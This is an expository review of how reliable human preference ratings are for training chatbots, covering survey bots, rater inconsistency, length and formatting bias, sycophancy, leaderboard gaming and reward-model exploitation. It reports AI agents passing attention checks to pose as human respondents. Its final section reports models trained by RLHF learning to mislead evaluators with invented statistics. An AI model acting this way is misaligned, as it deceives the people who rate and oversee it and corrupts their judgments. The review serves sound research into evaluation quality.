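An AI agent can also complete a whole survey by itself. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. A perfect record on attention checks is therefore no longer good evidence that a respondent was human or paying attention.

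Westwood's test does not show how many such agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood tested an agent on a survey but never showed that one could keep an account on a platform for months without being detected. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

The preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports a search for AI agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. The flagged respondents gave poor answers, whereas chatbots that took the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure, which suggests that the flagged respondents were older, scripted bots. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform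 were several times larger than the effect of AI.

According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific paid for this study and built the detector. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the detector. The trial also used four well-known AI products and Prolific's own agent, so it is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch an agent designed to escape detection.

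*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher numbers. Between 6% and 41% of online respondents failed tests meant to catch AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed online may have been distracted humans, since people probably concentrate better with a researcher in the room.

### What contractors report

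Evidence about people who rate chatbots for a living is more limited. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that hires some of these contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

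Other contractors check for AI use. They must judge "the overall pattern" and may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or reveal what made them suspicious. Warning signs include repetitive wording, frequent dashes and very fast work. Some honest people write or work this way, so a few of the dismissals may have been mistakes. An unknown number of AI users also go unnoticed.

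A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing at random without paying attention, and sometimes deliberately picking the worst answer to sabotage the training. Sabotage is worse than random choice, which favours neither answer, because it pushes the model the wrong way. The contractor wasn't sure "how much of a difference it actually makes", since hundreds of others were rating too.

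All this testimony comes from a handful of anonymous people who chose to speak to a journalist. It shows that AI use and sabotage happen, but not how often.

### Time limits, unclear standards and thin training

Working conditions can make careless answers more likely even among people who want to do well. If a contractor gets ten minutes for a task that takes fifteen to do properly, the last five may be unpaid or count against them. In the effort model, the time limit increases what a worker gives up by being careful. Unclear standards reduce the expected reward for care, because workers who can't tell what reviewers want can't expect extra reading to earn a better review. With poor training, even careful reading improves the judgment very little.

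The most detailed American figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America and TechEquity. The two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Among workers given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all those surveyed, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their work.

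Median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. That may encourage people to work quickly when tasks are available.

The union wants data workers to be able to organise and bargain, so it has an interest in showing that their conditions are bad and that bad conditions make AI worse. Workers are well placed to say whether they have enough time, but we can't work out from their complaints how many of their labels were wrong. The survey also covered data workers in general, not only people who compare chatbot answers.

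### Strain and mood

A rater's mood might also affect which answer they choose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. A rater who has spent the afternoon on prompts about self-harm might read both answers closely and still choose differently than they would have that morning.

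If raters make 20% of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the average chance rises by 3 points (20% × 15), and an even split becomes 53 to 47. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration and state that they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference raters. Nobody has measured either value. Most of what is known about strain comes from studies of content moderators, who review violent and abusive material.

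The proposed audit would have a company use timestamps and rater IDs to check whether a rater's choices drift during a session, or as distressing prompts become more common. Drift that remained after allowing for the topic, the model version and changes in the instructions would support the idea, and stable choices would count against it. Outsiders can only test whether finished chatbots are especially comforting to distressed users. That is much weaker evidence, because the company may have wanted a comforting chatbot.

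### Careless votes on public ranking sites

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated how random votes would affect Chatbot Arena's rankings, but they could not estimate how many votes are actually random. The site's filters were designed more to catch bots than bored people.

Votes alone don't show how many raters answered without paying attention, because a careless vote looks the same as an honest vote on a close pair. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, excluding ties. Every voter may have read both answers, with 60% preferring the winner. Or half the voters may have clicked at random while 70% of the rest preferred the winner. The result would also be 60% if four in five voters clicked at random and all the others preferred the winner.

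*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the same difficulty with paid raters. Agreement between voters isn't a reliable sign of whether they paid attention either. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science students to evaluate answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a filter that removed people for disagreeing would have removed these students.

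Zhao and colleagues think it may be easier to spot careless users than careless votes. People who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so a user whose overall ranking looks random stands out. But this check requires many votes from the same person, so it doesn't work for visitors who vote once and leave.

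## Do raters hold the preferences they report?

A rater can read both answers carefully and choose one without having a preference that would last even a week. A single choice isn't enough to tell whether the preference would last, so researchers have asked people the same question twice, reworded it, or shown them the answer they rejected as if they had chosen it, to see whether they object.

### One greeting, three scores

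Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that many preference labels are non-attitudes, searched two existing datasets for people who contradicted themselves. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from around the world chatted with AI models and scored the replies by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The site recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show people the number. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated how harmful each of 150 chatbot requests was. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, for one about trafficking children.

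Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Both figures include people who weren't inconsistent. The PRISM search matched prompts, but the same prompt can get very different answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In most of the others, people were presumably giving different scores to different answers, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to.

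An appendix makes the PRISM figure harder to interpret. It uses the same two cutoffs but lists 64 times as many similar pairs (43,933) and counts 55% of them as inconsistent. It doesn't explain why there are so many more pairs. The larger pool may include the replies people compared at the start of each conversation, when up to four models answered the same prompt.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It covers seven pairs of prompts, but the researchers thought four of them deserved different scores. In one, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details it keeps. The paper's breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies (44%) came from people who, as the researchers expected, scored the worse prompt as clearly more harmful.

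Ghafouri and colleagues looked for clearer contradictions by narrowing the PRISM cases to those where one person had given different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points. They sorted these by likely cause and called 25 (57%) non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another 14 (32%) were constructed preferences. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such a reply might seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Four were mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. The last looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

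The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to these 44 cases, which the researchers picked because identical replies got different scores. They don't report how many identical replies got the same score twice. They also classified the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, which helps explain why all 18 greetings, thank-yous and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. They accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Only four cases involved moral or political values, the judgments they worry about most, and they classified none of those four as non-attitudes.

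Some of the 44 may be sensible scores that differ because the same reply appeared alongside different replies. At the start of a PRISM conversation, people scored up to four replies together. A plain greeting could deserve a high score next to three clumsy ones and a low score next to three better ones. A developer would then be wrong to treat the scores as absolute, but the order of the replies on each screen could still be right, and a reward model trained on choices between answers learns only from the order.

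Later in the conversation, the chosen model produced two replies at a time, and these could be identical. A rater who saw the same reply twice might score one copy and leave the other slider alone. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, which would fit this explanation if the sliders started in the middle. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring on a scale takes more thought than choosing, and that this adds some noise to each person's answers.

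### The same request in different words

The researchers considered each of the other three PluriHarms pairs to be the same request in different words. These pairs make a better test, because a large gap between the scores can't be a response to a more harmful request.

| Request | Average harm score for each wording | Raters whose scores were over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
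| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the app question, more than a fifth of people changed their score by over 30 points, but the two averages were almost the same because the changes went in both directions. A developer who averaged the scores of a hundred raters would hardly notice the changes. The reactor question is more of a problem because the average fell by 15 points, and a larger crowd would not reverse that drop.

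One version of the reactor question mentioned ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person scored the first at 100 and the second at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues think people construct a preference from whichever words stand out. But someone with a firm preference about sabotage could still fail to recognise it if they knew little about reactors and took maximizing power for an ordinary engineering goal.

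This test can't separate the two explanations, and it used three pairs that a single researcher judged equivalent. When the team tried two reworded pairs on 15 new participants, two people changed a score by 15 points or more.

### Does removing inconsistent raters change the verdict?

The most striking claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If so, developers could be training safety filters on the wrong labels. But this claim uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated or reworded questions. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, the researchers calculated

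inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the rater's scores in random groups of prompts of the same size.

They interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. However, Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so a rater who notices the difference should give varied scores within a theme.

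Two hypothetical raters, Ann and Ben, would each repeat their own scores if asked again. Ann gives 90 to every prompt that touches on a sensitive theme and 10 to everything else. Her scores don't vary within a theme, so her ratio is 0. Ben gives 90 only to the most dangerous third of the prompts on each theme and 10 to the rest. His scores vary about as much within a theme as they do overall, so his ratio is close to 1. The measure makes Ben look unreliable, although he is as consistent as Ann and may be judging more carefully.

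This could also explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judgments tend to be more permissive. But people like Ann may look consistent because they treat whole topics as harmful, in which case removing everyone else leaves a stricter crowd.

The 18.6% figure is also hard to reproduce from the appendix, which describes a simulation with repeated samples of five raters. Compared with drawing the five from all raters, drawing them from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure may come from adding the 17 and the 11, which gives 18.7%, but only the 17 result from removing inconsistent raters. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce a better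 reward model.

### Defending the answer they rejected

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) uses a method from a 2005 psychology experiment. In that experiment, people chose between two faces, then researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu's 50 participants, recruited on Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's early dataset. After half of the choices, they saw one reply on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to explain why. Four times per person, the reply shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

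In one case, a participant picked a reply that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised that reply's "specific and accurate information".

People who can't tell which answer they preferred may not have preferred either. But the reasons they wrote suggest that this explains only some of the missed swaps:

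| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said it was the wrong reply | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In more than a third of the swaps, people described the reply they had originally chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. One praised extra details about Columbus that appeared only in that reply. These people remembered something they had liked, so they probably had a reason for their choice. They may not have reread the page before typing. AI models did most of the sorting, with a manual check, so the exact split is uncertain.

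Participants may also have stayed silent because they trusted the website. When a page tells people what they chose, they may assume they misclicked, or decide that complaining isn't worth risking their payment. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, although they hadn't objected to any swap when it happened.

Poor memory could explain many of the other cases. Each participant read 40 replies on unrelated subjects, and the page never showed the two replies side by side. To object, participants had to remember which reply they had clicked.

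The 42 cases in which people defended the swapped reply are the best evidence of weak preferences, but someone can prefer one answer and still find good things to say about the other. Wu would have had to present the same pairs again without a swap to find out whether the original choices meant anything, and the paper leaves that test for future work. The original choices matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Many of these pairs may have been hard to choose between.

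The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary rating work nothing swaps the labels and the developer keeps the rater's original click. Wu argues that developers needn't care whether people missed a swap or noticed it and kept quiet, since the label would be wrong either way, but this applies only if labels are being swapped. The experiment is a bigger problem for developers who check quality by asking raters to explain their choices, because people's explanations of choices they hadn't made were as long as explanations of their real choices and took as much time to write.

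### Who should get the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same questions more than once. Each question described two imaginary patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, years of life gained, number of children and past violent crimes. People answered 60 questions per session for up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

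The study had 1,410 participants. Excluding those who failed attention checks left 1,227, and 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these 404 people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

On the least stable question, people departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, which is more than halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from whichever answer came up more often only about 34% of the time over six tosses, or 38% over ten.

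Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had found something similar in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They analysed responses from 19 and 52 people in two smaller studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, people gave their usual answer over 99% of the time to questions on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time to controversial ones. All but five of the 52 changed their answer to at least one repeated question.

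In one controversial question, people chose between an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life and an obese patient who would gain 20. The underweight patient had waited two years longer and had an elderly dependent, while the obese patient would be able to work twice as many hours. The choices split 53% to 47%, and people gave an answer different from their own usual one about 14% of the time.

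People changed their answers more often when their own priorities put the two patients close together, so the changes weren't simply random. Both teams estimated those priorities from people's choices, by working out how much weight each person gave to each feature. Random answering could create a false version of this pattern, because someone who often answered at random would seem to give little weight to any feature, and every pair would look close. But Boerstler and colleagues still found the pattern after putting everyone's weights on a common scale. This suggests that many people had real priorities and wavered when those priorities didn't clearly favor one patient.

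### A change of mind or noise?

Someone who picks a different patient on Thursday than on Monday may have thought about it and changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes like this but ignore changes caused by tiredness or distraction. To try to tell them apart, they fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how well that person's models agreed across sessions. They then split people at the median, both by how steady their answers were and by how steady their models were.

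| Answers to repeated questions | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more on the feature that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | They did the same, but started with more complicated models |
| Unsteady | Steady | 55 | They went on weighing many features in much the same way |
| Unsteady | Shifting | 153 | The weights they gave to features changed a lot |

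If a rater starts by weighing all eight features and ends up going mostly by years of life gained, their choices alone don't show why. They may have worked out what matters to them, in which case the later answers are the better guide to their preferences, or they may have got tired and stopped reading the other features, in which case the earlier answers are better.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Wu's experiment suggests that researchers will also need to check those reasons. The kidney study suggests the same, because people with the steadiest answers tended to say they used more features than their choices implied.

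Some of the apparent shifts may come from the method, since 60 answers is a small sample for estimating how someone weighs eight features. To measure this problem in their own data, Boerstler and colleagues invented a decision-maker that always followed the same rules. Models fitted to its answers in different sessions agreed about 88% of the time, compared with about 80% for real people. More than half of the disagreement would have appeared even if nobody had changed how they decided, but real people did shift somewhat. Models fitted to two different people agreed about 74% of the time, only slightly less often than models fitted to the same person in different sessions.

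The group with unsteady answers and shifting models was also the hardest to predict. Models trained on a person's own choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the steadiest one. When the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, the errors in this group usually grew with time. If people had fixed priorities and only made random slips, the error rate would have stayed roughly level. Something was therefore probably changing, which could have been people's priorities or their patience.

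### Why inattention is not enough

All three research projects give reasons to doubt that one recorded choice reveals a lasting preference. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, which suggests that inattention isn't the only cause. However, they give no separate figures for those raters.

The kidney studies provide better evidence, because the researchers discarded sessions with failed attention checks and the same people answered both easy and hard questions. Random clicks land on the usual answer half the time, so a 1% rate of departures from it on the easy questions would mean that people clicked at random 2% of the time. They would have to click at random more than a quarter of the time to explain the departures on the controversial questions in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues. Similarly, only 5% of the PluriHarms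 raters gave very different scores to the two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs, compared with over 20% for the app and reactor questions.

On all three controversial questions, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. On the question about the underweight and obese patients, for example, unusual answers took an average of 13.7 seconds and usual ones 9.1. If people were giving up because the question was hard, as Krosnick's theory of satisficing would predict, their unusual answers should have been quicker. Misclicks don't explain much either, because the larger study asked people to confirm each choice and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

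Carelessness probably explains some of the instability. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the 153 people whose answers and models both shifted answered faster than the 55 for whom only the answers shifted. The kidney studies also kept only people who passed the checks and came back several times, so an ordinary crowd may well be less consistent on the same questions. These participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly, so doctors or kidney patients might waver less, or for different reasons.

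Indifference could account for much of the remaining inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who finds two patients equally deserving can choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday without changing their mind. The problem would then be that the form forces them to choose. Developers can't solve this by dropping the close calls, because they learn the most from those answers about how a person trades one consideration against another. When one patient is better off in every respect, nearly everyone chooses that patient, whatever their priorities.

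## What do raters go by when they lack the knowledge or time to judge the substance?

Suppose a rater with no medical training has to choose between an answer saying that two drugs are safe to take together and one saying that they aren't. The rater can't tell which is right, but can see that one answer is longer, has tidy headings and is worded confidently. People often answer an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing the switch, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called "attribute substitution". Here, the rater may judge which answer looks as if an expert wrote it instead of which is correct.

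A surface cue is an easily seen feature that raters use in place of quality. Relying on one can be sensible. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, a rater who knows nothing about the subject but always picks the longer one will be right 60% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from guessing. But raters who follow the same cue make the same mistakes, so they can look reliable on measures of agreement and consistency.

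### Length, formatting and waiting time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application whose users occasionally compare two answers from unnamed models. Nearly nine in ten of these users had a college degree. An answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the other, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The two figures don't add up to 100% because users could also call both answers good or both bad.

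An answer with 1,500 extra words usually contains more information, so some of those votes may have been for substance. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) partly separates the effect of length from that of substance. The study used 100 pairs of chatbot answers from the PRISM dataset and recruited 106 people on Prolific, 94 of whom passed an attention check. About half of the 94 read the answers, while the rest listened to a computer voice speak them. Both groups gave longer answers higher scores, but for the same increase in length, scores rose by 4.9 points out of 100 among readers and 3.5 among listeners.

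Readers and listeners were given identical words, so extra information can't explain the difference between the two groups. Readers can see at a glance that an answer is long, while listeners have to sit through it. But the difference is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Most of the length effect appeared in both groups, and that part could be a response to the content.

Formatted responses also seem to get more votes. Scale AI noticed that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, tended to rank low and often left out the marks that chat applications usually turn into headings, bold text and bulleted lists. When Scale AI adjusted the ranking for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. It fell back to ninth when Scale AI also adjusted for length and loading time, so it's hard to say how much the missing formatting had lowered its rank.

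In the same data, Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, even after controlling for length, formatting and model strength. It suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

### Confidence and agreement

A confident tone can make people miss mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers of varying assertiveness and found that crowdworkers were worse at spotting factual errors in the more assertive ones. Tone therefore affected even error marking, which is supposed to be more objective than asking raters which answer they like.

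Raters can also mistake agreement for quality. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken belief over a correct one.

Too much agreement is harder to define when someone is upset. A chatbot can comfort a user after a quarrel without agreeing that the other person was to blame. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) examined whether ordinary raters notice the difference. They gave an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once in its default style, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

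The researchers looked for three behaviours in the replies. Soothing means comforting the user, and reframing means offering another way to see the situation. Endorsing means agreeing with the user's account of what went wrong or who behaved badly, or intensifying the emotion. Replies in the friend and therapist styles both contained more soothing than replies in the default style, but the friend replies contained more endorsing than the default and the therapist replies contained less.

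In the study of ordinary raters, 94 American adults on Prolific each read one post and its three replies in random order. Using definitions of nine behaviours, three of each kind, they marked the ones they saw. They scored each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and for desirability. About three people rated each of the 90 replies, and two annotators from a university counselling programme separately coded 60 of them.

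A majority of the ordinary raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that both trained annotators identified. They caught 86% of the soothing and 67% of the reframing. When both annotators thought a form of endorsement was absent, the majority agreed 86% of the time, so ordinary raters were more likely to miss endorsement than to see it where the annotators didn't.

With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators also had trouble with endorsement. Their agreement on it was 0.40, where 1 is perfect, so their judgments can't be assumed correct, although the 30 instances were ones they both saw and were probably among the clearest. The ordinary raters also knew what to look for, so people who only have to say which reply is better would probably miss more.

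The three styles got similar scores for helpfulness: 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues conclude that such ratings overlook endorsement. But the styles didn't differ much in endorsement. The friend was 0.21 standard deviations above the default and the therapist 0.10 below it, so even raters who spotted every instance and disapproved might have given similar scores. The researchers also acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate when someone really has treated the user badly.

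### Position on the screen

Broukhim and colleagues presented the two answers in each pair one after the other and balanced the order across participants. Whichever answer came second scored about 2.6 points higher out of 100, among both readers and listeners.

Other layouts can favour the first answer. Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) shows two answers side by side. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these votes favoured the answer on the left. This fits Krosnick's finding that people favour early options in written lists and late ones in spoken lists. Broukhim's readers may have favoured the second answer, even though they were reading, because they saw the answers one at a time, as people hear options in a spoken list.

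The converted chats had another bias, because users tended to favour new answers from the company whose model they had already been talking to. They may have got used to that company's style, or chosen its model because they already liked its answers.

Position is the easiest cue to deal with because developers can randomize it, unlike length, which is part of the answer each model wrote.

### How a ranking site came to adjust for style

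In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, reached the top few places on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* remarked that nobody would expect it near the top three in a ranking of ability. The article's author read some of the comparisons and noticed that the model often used lists and line breaks. Style was only part of the explanation, because a rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost some votes by refusing too many requests.

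LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, responded that August with a way to adjust for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley–Terry model, which normally predicts votes from the strengths of the two models alone. With one style feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + γz))).

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the models, z measures how much longer A's answer is, and γ is the weight that voters give to length. To calculate z, LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, then rescaled the result. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

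The formula can separate the effect of length from a model's strength because the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If it wins more often when its answer is longer, the formula attributes some of its wins to length. LMSYS estimated weights for four features together: 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are equally strong, a length advantage of one standard deviation, worth about 43 Elo points, gives a model 56% of the votes, while the same advantage in lists gives it only 51%.

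Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the formula. The weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. A study that measures only one cue can easily attribute another cue's effect to it.

The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank on all prompts | After adjustment | Rank on hard prompts | After adjustment |
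|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

These changes don't prove that voters had overrated GPT-4o-mini. As LMSYS points out, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write answers that are both longer and better. The formula would then attribute votes to length when they were due to the reasoning. To rule this out, LMSYS would have to vary answer length in a randomized experiment, which it hoped to do later.

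The adjustment also covers only the features someone has thought to count. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive, and added emojis and emotional tone to the formula. Counting such features would not detect an invented statistic. The weights can also differ between tasks. Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of search tools for style in August 2025 because style affected those votes differently. For ordinary text, the style-adjusted ranking was the default view in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

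### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had an Elo score of 1417 on the site (reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to the newsletter article *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this put it in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version people could download was a different one, and AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the ranking.

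Three days after the announcement, the site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, it said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site promised to add the public version and tighten its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

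Meta also had many chances to learn what voters liked. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private versions of Meta's models on the site in the month before the release. The site let a few companies test many versions and publish only the best score. Some of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the same ranking and ran a few private tests of its own for the study.

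Testing many versions can raise the top score through luck or style. If 27 equally good versions each got a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. If the versions differ in tone and layout, choosing the top scorer also means choosing the style that voters like best, even if nobody at the company intended to.

The voters don't deserve much blame for this. They may have enjoyed the chatty version, and a company is entitled to build a model that people enjoy. Meta was most clearly at fault for advertising the score of a different model from the one it released.

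### Paid evaluators with too little time

A model might also learn to make wrong answers convincing in ways that are harder to detect than easily counted features such as emojis. Earlier researchers had usually induced this deliberately. Sharma and colleagues, for example, told the model to deceive people when they tested misleading answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) investigated whether it would happen without such instructions.

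The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests each.

The researchers then trained small open models with reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model for those. A pilot study showed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

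For the reading questions, the team hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork as evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, the team recruited ten computing and engineering students who knew the programming language. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

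The evaluators earned $3 for a correct reading judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. For program judgments, they earned from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a confident correct verdict. They judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which, on 250 questions for each task.

Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. They also made more mistakes. These are the percentages of all verdicts that were wrong, and of wrong answers that evaluators accepted:

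| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

In the first row, evaluators who read the argument and had the passage in front of them were wrong more than half the time after training, which is worse than flipping a coin. In the effort model, this means that q, the chance of judging well, fell below 0.50 even though b, the value of a good judgment, was above zero.

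Carelessness doesn't explain the decline. The reading evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for nine of the ten students, so the decline wasn't due to a few gullible people, although ten is a very small sample.

After training, the model's wrong answers were harder to catch. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic figures, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Before training, the model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model's arguments often contradicted themselves.

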